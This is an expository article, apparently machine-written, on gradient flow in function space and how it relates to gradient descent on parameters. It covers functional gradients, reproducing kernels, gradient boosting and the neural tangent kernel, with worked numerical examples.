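# Gradient flow in function space and its relation to gradient descent on parameters

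## Models as functions, and the gradient descent that trains them

Gradient flow in function space describes mathematically how a machine-learning model changes during training. A model such as a neural network has many adjustable values, called parameters, which training changes in small steps. People who use the model rarely deal with its parameters. They supply an input and receive an output, and the rule that connects the two is a function. The function-space description treats training as a smooth curve through a space of functions, along which some measure of error decreases. The more familiar description tracks the parameters instead. These two descriptions of the same training run can look very different, and translating between them takes some care.

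### Parameters, functions and loss

A model is a formula f(x; θ), where x is an input and θ is the full list of parameters. Each choice of θ gives one function of x. In a standard neural network, the formula is a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and then applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation, to every entry of the result. The parameters are the entries of these matrices.

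Training needs a score for how badly the model does, the loss. For one example with input x and correct answer y, the squared loss is (f(x) − y)²/2. Classification tasks usually call for cross-entropy instead. There the model outputs a score f_k(x) for every class k, and *Convexified Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) gives the loss on an example of class y as

−f_y(x) + log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)).

With two classes and equal scores, this loss is log 2, about 0.69. If the correct class's score is 3 higher, the loss drops to about 0.05. Halverson (2026) explains in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* that language models train on the same loss, where the "class" is the next token (a word or a fragment of one), which the model predicts from the tokens before it.

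The training loss L is the average loss over all training examples. It depends only on the model's outputs on the training inputs, so it is a functional, a map that assigns a number to any function, including functions that no network computes. In *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019) split the training objective into the architecture, which maps parameters to a function, and the loss functional, which maps that function to a number.

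### Gradient descent and gradient flow

The gradient ∇L(θ) lists the partial derivatives of the loss, one for each parameter, and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the other way:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old).

The number η is the step size, or learning rate. In practice, stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples, and the optimizer Adam rescales it separately for each parameter. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) stress in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the whole procedure is open to inspection, because the architecture, data, objective and update rule are all explicit and a researcher can record every weight and gradient during training. They see complexity as the obstacle to a theory, since the many parameters interact nonlinearly.

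Finite steps are awkward to analyse, so theorists often shrink them. The research institute RBC Borealis derives the limit in a tutorial by moving terms around in the update rule: (θ_new − θ_old)/η = −∇L(θ_old). The left side is a change divided by a small increment. As η goes to zero it becomes a derivative, and the rule becomes a differential equation, gradient flow:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

Here t is training time. Each step of size η advances t by η, so n steps take the model to t = ηn. A hundred steps of 0.01 and a thousand steps of 0.001 both reach t = 1. When the step size varies during training, the elapsed time is the sum of the steps. *Renormalizable Spectral-Shell Dynamics as the Origin of Neural Scaling Laws* (2025) uses this to treat a learning-rate schedule as a change of speed along a fixed curve. Euler's method approximates the solution of a differential equation with short straight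 moves, and *Convergence of gradient flow for learning convolutional neural networks* (2026) describes gradient descent as Euler's method applied to gradient flow.

A single parameter w with loss (w − 2)²/2 illustrates how gradient descent approaches gradient flow as the step size η shrinks. The gradient is w − 2, so each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − η. Starting from w = 0, gradient descent reaches 2 − 2(1 − η)ⁿ after n steps, while the flow reaches 2 − 2e^(−t) at time t. At t = 1, the flow is at 1.264. Ten steps with η = 0.1 give 1.303, and a hundred steps with η = 0.01 give 1.268.

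A neural network's parameters could diverge to infinity in finite time, in which case the flow would not exist for all time. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) rules this out for losses that are bounded below and whose gradient is locally Lipschitz, meaning that within any bounded region the gradient changes by at most a constant times the distance moved. Along the flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the parameters. Because the loss is bounded below, its total decrease is finite, which limits how far the parameters can move in a finite time. The theorem covers networks with smooth activations such as tanh and GELU, trained with squared or logistic loss. It does not cover the common activation ReLU, max(0, z), because ReLU has a kink at zero.

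### Functions as vectors

Describing a curve through functions requires a space that contains them. Functions can be treated as vectors because we can add them and multiply them by numbers, input by input. For example, the sum f + g takes x to f(x) + g(x). On a dataset of m inputs, a function with one output amounts to a list of m numbers, so the space is the ordinary m-dimensional vector space. Over all possible inputs, the space usually has infinitely many dimensions.

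Lengths and angles come from an inner product, a rule that takes two vectors to a number as the dot product does. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*, use

⟨f, g⟩ = ∫ f(x) g(x) p(x) dx,

where p(x) is the probability density of the input x in the data. This is the average of the product f(x)g(x) over inputs. The squared distance between two functions is then their mean squared difference, and functions that disagree only on inputs that never occur have distance zero. Squared loss becomes half the squared distance from the model to the target function. The choice of inner product is a real choice, because it also fixes which direction in function space counts as steepest, and with it the functional gradient.

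A kernel K(x, x′) is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. It must be symmetric, and the sum Σ c_i c_j K(x_i, x_j) must never be negative, whatever the inputs x_i and the coefficients c_i. The dot product of two lists of features, one computed from each input, meets these conditions. The function exp(−(x − x′)²) also meets them. It equals 1 when the two numbers are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Kernels matter for training because a step that corrects the output on one input also shifts the output on others, and the tangent kernel measures how much.

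### Convex in the outputs, usually not in the parameters

A function is convex if the straight segment between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Minimising a differentiable convex function is comparatively easy, because every point where the gradient is zero is a global minimum.

Squared loss is convex in the model's output because it is a parabola. Cross-entropy is convex in the model's scores because it is a linear term plus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) extends this convexity from single outputs to whole functions. For functions f and g and α between 0 and 1, the output of αf + (1 − α)g at each training input is the same mixture of the outputs of f and g. By convexity, its loss there is at most the same mixture of their losses. Averaging over the dataset preserves this inequality, so L is convex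 as a functional.

The argument fails for parameters, because averaging two parameter settings does not in general average the functions they compute. Linear regression is an exception. Its output is linear in the parameters, so its squared loss is convex in them, and gradient descent with a small enough step reaches the global minimum. In a network with hidden neurons, however, swapping two of them along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged, so if one setting fits the data perfectly, the swapped setting does too. Halfway between the two settings, the swapped neurons become identical, which generally changes the function and worsens the fit. The loss is then higher at the midpoint than at either setting, so it is not convex in the parameters.

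The shape of the loss landscape depends on the network's size. *A qualitative difference between gradient flows of convex functions* (2023) cites Safran and Shamir's proof that networks with relatively few parameters generally have many local minima that are not global. When a network has more parameters than the data require, the parameter settings that fit the data perfectly tend to form a high-dimensional surface.

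The difficulty remains in function space. The loss is convex there, but the set of functions that a given architecture can compute usually is not. For example, a linear network with two inputs, one hidden neuron and two outputs can compute only matrices of rank at most one. It can copy the first input to the first output and set the second output to zero, or copy the second input to the second output and set the first output to zero. The average of these two functions halves both inputs, which requires a matrix of rank two, so the network cannot compute it. A straight line towards the best function may therefore leave the set immediately, in which case training has to take an indirect path within the set.

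### The product model

In a much smaller example, the set of functions is simple, so any difficulty must come from the parameters. The model is f(x) = ax, a line through the origin with slope a, and the dataset has one point, x = 1 with y = 2. The output at x = 1 is a, so the loss is (a − 2)²/2. As a function of the slope, this is a parabola with its minimum at a = 2.

The slope a can be parametrised in different ways. The direct model sets a = w. The product model sets a = uv, which makes f(x) = uvx a two-layer network with one hidden neuron and no nonlinearity. *The proton structure one mode at a time* (Chiefa, Del Debbio and Kenway, 2026), a study of networks that infer the proton's inner structure from collision data, makes almost the same comparison and adds a third version, a = θ³. All three versions can produce every slope and nothing else, but their training dynamics differ.

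In the product model, many parameter pairs give the same function. Multiplying u by any nonzero number c and dividing v by c doesn't change the slope, so (1, 2), (2, 1), (0.1, 20) and (−1, −2) all have slope 2 and loss zero. The loss is not convex in u and v, because the midpoint of (1, 2) and (−1, −2) is (0, 0), where the slope is 0 and the loss is 2.

The chain rule gives the partial derivatives (uv − 2)v with respect to u and (uv − 2)u with respect to v. The corresponding flow, du/dt = (2 − uv)v and dv/dt = (2 − uv)u, also serves as the warm-up case for larger linear networks in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021). One step of gradient descent with η = 0.1 from slope 1 already separates the models:

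| Start | Gradient | After one step | New slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | −1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| (u, v) = (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1.1, 1.1) | 1.21 |
| (u, v) = (2, 0.5) | (−0.5, −2) | (2.05, 0.7) | 1.435 |

All three rows start from the same function with the same loss and use the same step size.

At (0, 0), both partial derivatives of the product model's loss are zero, so gradient descent that starts there never moves, although the loss is 2. The derivative of the loss with respect to the slope is not zero there, since (a − 2)²/2 has derivative −2 at a = 0. The direct model therefore moves away from w = 0, and its first step, with step size 0.1, takes w to 0.2. The product model also reaches slope 0.2 after one such step if it starts from (0, 1), which computes the same zero function as (0, 0).

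Trager and colleagues call a stationary point spurious if it comes from the parametrisation, as (0, 0) does, and pure if it is also stationary in function space, as every pair with uv = 2 is. They also prove that a spurious point is a saddle, neither a minimum nor a maximum, whenever parameters arbitrarily close to it compute the same function without being stationary. The point (0, 0) meets this condition because the pairs (0, ε) compute the same function and are not stationary for any nonzero ε, however small. We can also see directly that it is a saddle, since a small move along u = v lowers the loss and a small move along u = −v raises it.

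### Questions about the function's path

In the direct model, the slope obeys da/dt = 2 − a under gradient flow, so its current value determines its whole future. In the product model, the current slope is not enough, as the last two rows of the table suggest. In general, predicting how the function will change may require tracking the parameters as well as the function itself. Zhang and colleagues call this the closure problem, and Tao (2026), in *When Parameter Gradient Flows Close in Representation Space*, works out which starting points avoid it for certain models.

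The parameterization can also affect where the flow ends. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026), which studies networks that process sequences, compares ordinary training with direct descent on a few summary quantities that determine the loss. Ordinary training may follow the same path at a different speed, take a different path to the same solution, or reach a different solution than direct descent. The small models here show similar variety. With a = θ³, the flow stalls at θ = 0, so from every negative θ it slowly approaches that point and ends at slope 0. In the product model, only starts with u = −v flow into (0, 0), and all others reach slope 2.

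Gradient descent with finite steps can end somewhere the flow does not. With a = θ³, a start at θ = −1.5 and η = 0.08, the first step jumps across zero to θ ≈ 1.40, and descent then settles at slope 2, which the flow from the same start never reaches. Smaller discrepancies can also build up. *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) studies the product model with target 1 and shows that gradient flow preserves the difference of the squared factors, here u² − v², while finite steps change it. In the last row of the table, one step changes it from 3.75 to 3.7125.

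## Gradient flow on a space of functions

The gradient of a loss with respect to the parameters is a finite list of partial derivatives. A function usually has values at infinitely many inputs, so a finite list is not enough for a gradient with respect to the function. Directional derivatives still make sense, because they only require adding a small multiple of one function to another. An inner product on the function space then lets us define a gradient from these derivatives.

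### The first variation and the functional gradient

Let L be a functional, f the current function and h another function, the direction of the nudge. The first variation of L at f in the direction h is

δL[f; h] = d/dε L(f + εh), evaluated at ε = 0.

Shen, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) start from this definition in *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads*, which studies training rules that treat some occurrences of the model as constant and differentiate the others. They stress that the first variation depends only on f and h, not on any parametrisation.

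For the single data point x = 1, y = 2, the squared loss is L(f) = (f(1) − 2)²/2, and its first variation in the direction h is (f(1) − 2)h(1). At the zero function this equals −2h(1). So raising the output at x = 1 by a small ε lowers the loss by about 2ε, and changes at other inputs have no effect.

The first variation takes a direction to a number. A gradient has to be a function, because gradient descent subtracts it from f. The conversion needs a Hilbert space, which is a vector space with an inner product and no gaps: if the members of a sequence get arbitrarily close to one another, the sequence has a limit in the space. By the Riesz representation theorem, every continuous linear map from a Hilbert space to the numbers is the inner product with exactly one vector. When the first variation is linear and continuous in h, there is therefore a unique function ∇L(f), the functional gradient,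 with

δL[f; h] = ⟨∇L(f), h⟩ for every h.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives ⟨∇L(f), h⟩ ≥ −‖∇L(f)‖ ‖h‖, so among all directions h of a given length, the negative gradient lowers the loss fastest. But the inner product defines length, so a different inner product gives a different steepest direction. nLab's *gradient flow* defines the gradient as the inverse metric applied to the derivative, which makes this dependence explicit.

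The gradient depends on the choice of inner product, even for a dataset with two inputs. A function is then a pair (f₁, f₂), and the loss (f₁² + f₂²)/2 has first variation f₁h₁ + f₂h₂ whichever inner product is used. Under the ordinary dot product, the gradient is (f₁, f₂), and steepest descent from (1, 1) follows a straight line to (0, 0). Under the inner product f₁h₁ + 4f₂h₂, a change in the second output is twice as long as an equal change in the first. The gradient becomes (f₁, f₂/4), and descent from (1, 1) follows a curve along which the first output decays at four times the rate of the second.

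The same curve can also be steepest descent for two different functionals. *{ Euclidean, Metric, and Wasserstein } Gradient Flows* (2016) gives the example of the heat equation, which describes how temperature evens out. The equation is the gradient flow of the Dirichlet energy (half the integral of the squared slope) under the usual inner product, and also the gradient flow of an entropy under a distance between probability distributions.

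### The gradients of squared loss and cross-entropy

The simplest gradients arise in L², the space of square-integrable functions with the inner product that averages over the data distribution. Let L be the population loss, the average over the whole distribution of examples (x, y) and not just over a training set. For squared loss the first variation is the average of (f(x) − y)h(x). Averaging over y first, with x fixed, replaces y by f\*(x), the mean answer for input x. The gradient is therefore

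∇L(f) = f − f\*.

For cross-entropy, let p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)) be the model's probability for class k. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score f_k is p_k(x) − 1 if k is the correct class and p_k(x) otherwise. After averaging over the labels, the k-th component of the gradient is p_k(x) minus the true probability of class k given x. Suppose there are two classes with equal scores at x, and the first has a true probability of 90%. The gradient at x is then (−0.4, 0.4), so descent raises the first score and lowers the second.

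In both cases the gradient at x depends only on what happens at x. *Greedy Function Approximation* (Friedman, 1999) describes this as treating the function's value at each input as a separate parameter. This independence is a problem with a finite dataset, because the gradient doesn't determine how the function should change at inputs outside the dataset.

### Finite data and reproducing kernels

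The training loss depends on f only through its values at the n training inputs. If the inner product also averages over those inputs alone, the gradient of the squared loss is f(x_i) − y_i at x_i and undefined at every other input, because two functions that agree on the training inputs count as the same vector.

If the length of a function is measured by averaging over a continuous distribution of inputs, the loss on finite training data has no gradient. Let h be a narrow spike of height 1 around one training input. As the spike narrows, the first variation in the direction h stays the same but the length of h shrinks to zero. The loss therefore falls by a fixed amount for an ever smaller distance moved, so its steepness is unbounded. Friedman's remedy is to impose smoothness, because on finite data "strength must be borrowed from nearby points".

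A reproducing kernel Hilbert space builds this borrowing into the inner product. It is a Hilbert space of functions in which evaluation at any input is continuous, so that functions a small distance apart also have similar values there. Narrow spikes of height 1 can no longer have tiny length. Because evaluation at x is linear and continuous, the Riesz theorem provides a function k_x in the space with

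⟨k_x, f⟩ = f(x) for every f in the space.

The reproducing kernel is K(x, x′) = ⟨k_x, k_x′⟩, and k_x is the function K(x, ·). Conversely, Dombry and Duchamps (2026) recall in *A functional central limit theorem for kernel gradient flow* that every kernel is the reproducing kernel of exactly one such space, by Aronszajn's theorem. They also derive the bound |f(x)| ≤ √K(x, x) ‖f‖, so when K(x, x) is bounded, convergence in the norm implies uniform convergence.

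The gradient follows in two steps. Write ℓ′_i for the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the output f(x_i). The first variation of the training loss is (1/n) Σ ℓ′_i h(x_i). Replacing each h(x_i) by ⟨K(x_i, ·), h⟩ turns this sum into an inner product with h, and the other factor is the gradient:

∇L(f)(x) = (1/n) Σ ℓ′_i K(x_i, x).

For squared loss, ℓ′_i is the error f(x_i) − y_i. For two-class cross-entropy with labels 0 and 1, it is the predicted probability of class 1 minus the label. The gradient is thus a sum of the errors at the data points, each spread over other inputs by the kernel.

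With the single data point x = 1, y = 2, every gradient is a multiple of K(1, x). Any descent that starts at the zero function and ends up fitting the point must therefore end at 2K(1, x)/K(1, 1). Three kernels give three different functions:

| Kernel K(x, x′) | Fitted function | Value at x = 0 | Value at x = 1 | Value at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−(x − x′)²) | 2 exp(−(x − 1)²) | 0.74 | 2 | 0.74 |
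| xx′ | 2x | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All three have zero training loss. The data alone do not determine the value at x = 2, which also depends on the kernel or, for other methods, on the class of models. The middle row is the direct model f(x) = wx.

### The flow and how fast the loss falls

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Learning with Neural Tangent Kernels*, define gradient flow on functions by the same equation as gradient flow on parameters:

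df/dt = −∇L(f).

The solution is a curve of functions f_t. By the chain rule, the loss changes at the rate given by the first variation in the direction of motion:

dL/dt = ⟨∇L(f), df/dt⟩ = −‖∇L(f)‖².

This energy-decay identity holds whether or not L is convex. The loss never rises, and it stops falling only where the gradient is zero. In a reproducing kernel Hilbert space with squared loss, the squared norm of the gradient is (1/n²) Σ e_i e_j K(x_i, x_j), where e_i is the error on example i and the sum runs over all pairs. Errors of the same sign on inputs that are similar under the kernel therefore speed up the decrease.

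The population squared loss in L² has an exact solution. Its gradient is f − f\*, so

f_t = f\* + e^(−t)(f₀ − f\*).

The function moves in a straight line towards f\*, and the error at every input shrinks by the same factor. About 37% of the error remains at t = 1 and 10% at t = 2.3. The loss above its minimum is half the squared distance to f\*, so it shrinks as e^(−2t). The minimum loss comes from noise in y, which no function of x can remove.

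This behaviour is typical of strongly convex functionals. L is μ-strongly convex if it remains convex after subtracting (μ/2)‖f‖². The excess loss L(f) − L(f\*), where f\* now denotes the minimiser of L, is then at most ‖∇L(f)‖²/(2μ). By the energy-decay identity, the excess loss therefore falls at a rate of at least 2μ times its current value. *Understanding Accelerated Gradient Methods* (2023) uses this argument to bound the excess loss at time t by e^(−2μt) times its initial value. *Acceleration via Symplectic Discretization of High-Resolution Differential Equations* (2019) proves that the distance to the minimiser shrinks at least as fast as e^(−μt). The population squared loss has μ = 1 and meets both bounds exactly.

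For a functional that is convex but not strongly convex, the guarantee is weaker. *A qualitative difference between gradient flows of convex functions* gives a short proof based on the quantity

V(t) = t(L(f_t) − L(f\*)) + ½‖f_t − f\*‖².

Its derivative is L(f_t) − L(f\*) − ⟨∇L(f_t), f_t − f\*⟩ − t‖∇L(f_t)‖². By convexity, the first three terms add up to at most zero, so V never increases. Hence t times the excess loss is at most V(0), and

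L(f_t) − L(f\*) ≤ ‖f₀ − f\*‖²/(2t).

The same paper shows that the excess loss eventually falls faster than 1/t, but in infinitely many dimensions it can be only slightly faster. For one fixed quadratic functional, the excess loss can fall as slowly as any chosen decreasing function with a finite integral, depending on the starting point. The error in that example splits into independent components, some of which decay at rates arbitrarily close to zero.

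Kernel methods have slow components of this kind. For squared loss in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, Dombry and Duchamps write the gradient as Bf − C, where B is a linear operator that averages f(x)K(x, ·) over the inputs and C is a fixed function. If B multiplies some component of the function by λ, the error in that component decays as e^(−λt). When the kernel is bounded, these multipliers have a finite sum, so in an infinite-dimensional space some of them are arbitrarily close to zero. Therefore no single exponential rate holds for every starting point, even though the loss is quadratic.

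Cross-entropy can lack a minimiser. For a single example of class 1 with two-class score z, the loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), which approaches zero only as z goes to infinity. Gradient flow from z = 0 follows dz/dt = 1/(1 + e^z), which gives z + e^z = 1 + t. The loss is 0.107 at t = 10 and 0.0103 at t = 100, so it falls roughly as 1/t while the score grows like log t. For general convex functionals without a minimiser, the loss converges to its greatest lower bound, but *A qualitative difference between gradient flows of convex functions* shows that the convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

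### Existence and uniqueness

A differential equation need not have exactly one solution. For the loss −|a|^(3/2) of a single number a, the flow starting from a = 0 has at least two solutions, a = 0 for all t and a = (3t/4)². Uniqueness fails because the gradient's rate of change is unbounded near 0. If the gradient is locally Lipschitz, the Picard–Lindelöf theorem gives a unique solution for a short time, in a Hilbert space as well as in finite dimensions. If the gradient also grows at most in proportion to ‖f‖, the solution cannot diverge in finite time, so it exists for all t. Dombry and Duchamps check both conditions for kernel gradient flow with a bounded, continuous kernel and a loss whose second derivative is bounded, which covers squared loss and two-class cross-entropy.

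A convex functional can have a unique gradient flow even if it is not smooth. *Causal Sobolev spaces and gradient flows* (2026) restates a theorem of Brézis for functionals that are convex and lower semicontinuous, meaning that the value at a limit never exceeds the limit of the values. Exactly one gradient flow starts from each point where such a functional is finite, and from each limit of such points. Where the functional has a kink, several vectors can serve as its gradient, and the flow uses the shortest. For the loss |a − 2|, the flow from a = 0 moves at speed 1, reaches 2 at t = 2 and stays there, because 0 is one of the possible gradients at the kink. The theorem also applies to the Dirichlet energy, which Picard–Lindelöf does not cover because the energy is infinite for many functions in L².

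### Explicit and proximal steps

A computer has to follow the flow in finite steps. The explicit step is gradient descent with the functional gradient:

f_new = f_old − η∇L(f_old).

The proximal step solves a small optimisation problem instead. It chooses f_new to minimise

L(f) + ‖f − f_old‖²/(2η).

The second term penalises moving far from f_old, and a small η makes the penalty strong. Setting the gradient of the sum to zero gives f_new = f_old − η∇L(f_new), which is the explicit step with the gradient taken at f_new instead of f_old. The explicit step is Euler's method, and the proximal step is its implicit version, as *A Unified Convergence Analysis of First Order Convex Optimization Methods* (2021) notes. The explicit step minimises the same sum with L replaced by its linear approximation at f_old.

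On the population squared loss, an explicit step multiplies the error by 1 − η and a proximal step multiplies it by 1/(1 + η). With η = 0.1 these factors are 0.900 and 0.909, on either side of the flow's e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905. With η = 3 they are −2 and 0.25, so the explicit step doubles the size of the error while the proximal step still reduces it. For any loss, a proximal step can never increase the loss, because it can always stay at f_old with no penalty. However, each proximal step requires solving an optimisation problem.

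The proximal step also has the advantage of using only the loss and a distance. The explicit step has to subtract one function from another and needs an inner product to define the gradient, so it has no meaning in a metric space where only distances are available. The proximal problem can still be posed there. Mathematicians call the resulting sequence a minimising movement scheme and obtain a flow by letting η go to zero. *Lecture Notes on Gradient Flows and Optimal Transport* (Daneri and Savaré, 2010) proves that the scheme converges under a convexity condition along shortest paths and a further geometric condition on the distance. The main application in the notes is to probability distributions, which also describe very wide neural networks.

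The limiting flow in a metric space needs a definition of its own, and the energy-decay identity supplies one. Along any smooth curve in a Hilbert space,

dL/dt = ⟨∇L(f), df/dt⟩ ≥ −‖∇L(f)‖ ‖df/dt‖ ≥ −½‖∇L(f)‖² − ½‖df/dt‖².

Both inequalities become equalities only when df/dt = −∇L(f). A curve along which the loss falls at least as fast as the right-hand side must therefore be the gradient flow. This condition involves only the lengths of df/dt and ∇L(f), and both have metric versions. The length of df/dt becomes the speed of the curve, which is the distance it covers per unit of time. The length of ∇L(f) becomes the slope of L at f, which is the greatest rate at which L can decrease per unit of distance. *Metric gradient flows and variational principles* (Domínguez Corella, 2026) defines a gradient flow by the integrated form of this inequality.

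### Gradient boosting

Gradient boosting takes explicit steps directly in function space. The model is a sum of simple functions, usually small decision trees, and each round adds a tree that points roughly along the negative gradient. A regression tree of depth d applies up to d yes-or-no tests to an input, such as whether its third coordinate is below 0.4, and outputs a constant for each combination of results. Software such as XGBoost and LightGBM has made boosted trees a standard method for tabular data.

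Mason, Bartlett and colleagues gave a general form of the procedure in *Boosting Algorithms as Gradient Descent* (1999). Each round looks through a class of base functions for the h with the largest value of −⟨∇L(f), h⟩, then adds a multiple of it to f. AdaBoost, an earlier method that repeatedly trains a classifier with extra weight on badly classified examples, is this procedure with loss e^(−yf(x)) and labels y = ±1. The weight on each example is proportional to the size of the loss derivative there. The procedure also allows other losses, and they tried one that levels off for badly misclassified examples. On nine datasets it generally gave lower test error than AdaBoost, especially when they corrupted some of the labels.

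Friedman instead fits a tree to the negative gradient by least squares. This works for any differentiable loss, because fitting the tree is always a least-squares regression. A line search then sets how much of the tree to add, often separately for each leaf. Current implementations also multiply the tree by a small step size η.

Consider squared loss, four data points and trees of depth 1, which make a single split. Boosting starts from the best constant, which here is the mean answer, 3. With the inner product that averages over the data, the negative gradient at each point is the residual, the answer minus the prediction:

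| x | y | Starting prediction | Negative gradient | Tree | Prediction after one round, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 | −1 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.3 |

The squared residuals sum to 14. Splitting after the first, second or third input would lower that sum by 5.33, 4 or 12 respectively, so the tree splits after the third and outputs the mean residual on each side. This round lowers the loss from 1.75 to 1.465, while an exact gradient step of the same size would have lowered it to 1.4175. The approximation also moves the prediction at x = 2 from the correct value, 3, to 2.9, because that point shares a leaf with two points whose predictions were too high.

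However, the tree defines an update at every input. If the threshold lies halfway between the last two points, at 3.5, the new model predicts 2.9 at x = 3.2 and 3.3 at x = 10. Trees thus extend the update to all inputs, as the kernel does in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space.

Sometimes the fitted tree is zero even though the gradient is not. *Infinitesimal gradient boosting* (Dombry and Duchamps, 2021) gives an example with four inputs at the corners of a square. The answers are 1 at two opposite corners and −1 at the other two. Starting from f = 0, any vertical or horizontal split that separates the points leaves one 1 and one −1 on each side, so a tree of depth 1 outputs zero everywhere. Boosting stops immediately, with every residual still at 1 or −1, even though the loss is convex in the function.

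The obstacle here is the use of depth-1 trees. Their sums have the form a(x₁) + b(x₂), and the zero function is the best fit of that form. This agrees with a convergence theorem that Mason and colleagues state for convex losses whose gradient has a bounded rate of change. If the algorithm finds the best base function in each round, uses a prescribed step size, and can choose the negative of any base function, then every limit point of the sequence minimises the loss over linear combinations of base functions, but not necessarily over a larger set of functions.

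### The small-step limit of boosting

As η shrinks and the number of rounds grows in proportion to 1/η, boosting should approach the solution of a differential equation in function space. *Behavior of linear L2-boosting algorithms in the vanishing learning rate asymptotic* (Dombry and Esstafa, 2020) proves this for squared loss and base learners whose output depends linearly on the residuals. In this case, the differential equation is linear.

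Ordinary trees are harder to treat because a fitted tree is not a linear, or even continuous, function of the residuals. A tiny change in one residual can change which split is best, and so the whole tree, which means the direction of motion isn't Lipschitz. Dombry and Duchamps avoid this by using "softmax" trees. At each split, the algorithm draws several random candidates and picks one with probability proportional to exp(βΔ), where Δ is the reduction in squared error and β ≥ 0 is a constant. When β = 0, all candidates are equally likely, and as β grows, the best one is almost always chosen. For finite β, the average tree varies smoothly enough with the residuals for the usual existence theorem to apply.

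They prove that the model after t/η rounds converges to a deterministic curve f_t as η goes to zero, uniformly over inputs and over any bounded stretch of time. The curve is the unique solution of

df/dt = T(f),

where T(f) is the average of the random trees that boosting could add at f. The discrepancy at small η is of order √η. A rough count explains this size. Each of the t/η trees deviates randomly from the average and enters with weight η, and independent deviations add up like the square root of their number, which gives η√(t/η) = √(tη).

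The training loss never rises along the limiting curve. For trees of depth d, it tends to zero if some set of at most d coordinates distinguishes all the training inputs and the loss satisfies mild conditions, which squared loss and cross-entropy meet. The four-corner example satisfies the condition on coordinates with depth 2 but not with depth 1. For regression, the fitted function eventually matches every training answer, including its noise, which is why practitioners usually stop boosting early. The limit is continuous in the input, although every tree has jumps, because the random splits put the jumps in different places and averaging smooths them out.

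How the trees choose their splits determines whether this limit is a gradient flow. Under squared loss with β = 0, the splits don't depend on the residuals, so T(f) is a sum of residuals weighted by a fixed kernel, and the limit is a kernel gradient flow. The kernel measures how often two inputs land in the same leaf, with more weight for leaves with few training points. With β > 0, the splits, and therefore the kernel, depend on the residuals. *Gradient Boosting Performs Gaussian Process Inference* (2022) describes boosting rounds as stochastic gradient descent with a kernel that changes with f and approaches a fixed kernel as the gradient vanishes.

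In *A large-sample theory for infinitesimal gradient boosting*, Dombry and Duchamps (2022) show that the limiting curve converges to a deterministic one as the number of examples n grows, and that the test error decreases along this infinite-data curve. In their 2026 paper, they show that the difference between the finite-data and infinite-data curves, multiplied by √n, converges to a Gaussian process, so a hundred times more data makes the typical deviation ten times smaller. The proof requires very small leaves to be rare enough. When the inputs have a density bounded away from zero, this rules out the standard choice of drawing candidate split positions uniformly, except for trees with β = 0, for which Dombry and Duchamps sketch a separate argument.

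## How a parameter update moves the function

Gradient boosting adds a chosen change directly to the function, whereas training a neural network changes the function only through its parameters. The chain rule relates the change in the parameters to the resulting change in the function.

### The tangent kernel

Write ∇f(x) for the gradient of the output at x with respect to the parameters. By the chain rule, the gradient of the training loss combines the output gradients at the training inputs, weighted by the loss derivatives ℓ′_i:

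∇L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ′_i ∇f(x_i).

Under gradient flow, the parameters have velocity −∇L(θ). The output at any input x, inside or outside the training set, changes at the rate ∇f(x) · dθ/dt. Substituting the velocity gives

df/dt(x) = −(1/n) Σ K(x, x_i) ℓ′_i, with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) derived this equation for neural networks in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and gave K its name. K is a kernel because it is the dot product of two lists of features, here the partial derivatives of the output.

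For squared loss, ℓ′_i is the error at x_i, which determines how the output there should change. The kernel determines how that correction spreads to other inputs. In the model f(x) = ax + b, the partial derivatives with respect to a and b are x and 1, so K(x, x′) = xx′ + 1. Suppose the only training input is 1 and the output there is too low. Then K(1, 1) = 2, K(2, 1) = 3, K(−1, 1) = 0 and K(−2, 1) = −1. When the output at 1 has risen by 0.2, the output at 2 has risen by 0.3 and the output at −2 has fallen by 0.1. The line pivots about its point at x = −1, where the output does not change.

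The derivation uses only the chain rule, so under gradient flow the equation is exact for every differentiable model, whatever its size or architecture. ReLU networks need some care because they are not differentiable at the kinks. Du et al. (2018) point out in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* that the flow there is, strictly speaking, a differential inclusion, which permits several velocities at the same point. For a model with several outputs, K(x, x′) is a matrix whose entry in row j and column k is ∇f_j(x) · ∇f_k(x′).

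The right-hand side is the negative functional gradient in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space of K, so the function always moves in the direction of steepest descent under the current kernel's inner product. The kernel stays fixed if the model is linear in its parameters, but in a neural network the kernel and its inner product generally change as the parameters change.

### The same function at different speeds

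In the product model f(x) = uvx, the partial derivatives are vx and ux, so K(x, x′) = (u² + v²)xx′. With the single data point x = 1, y = 2, the slope a = uv obeys

da/dt = (u² + v²)(2 − a).

| Parameters | Slope | K(1, 1) | Speed of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 (direct model) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (u, v) = (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (u, v) = (4, 0.25) | 1 | 16.0625 | about 16.06 |
| (u, v) = (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
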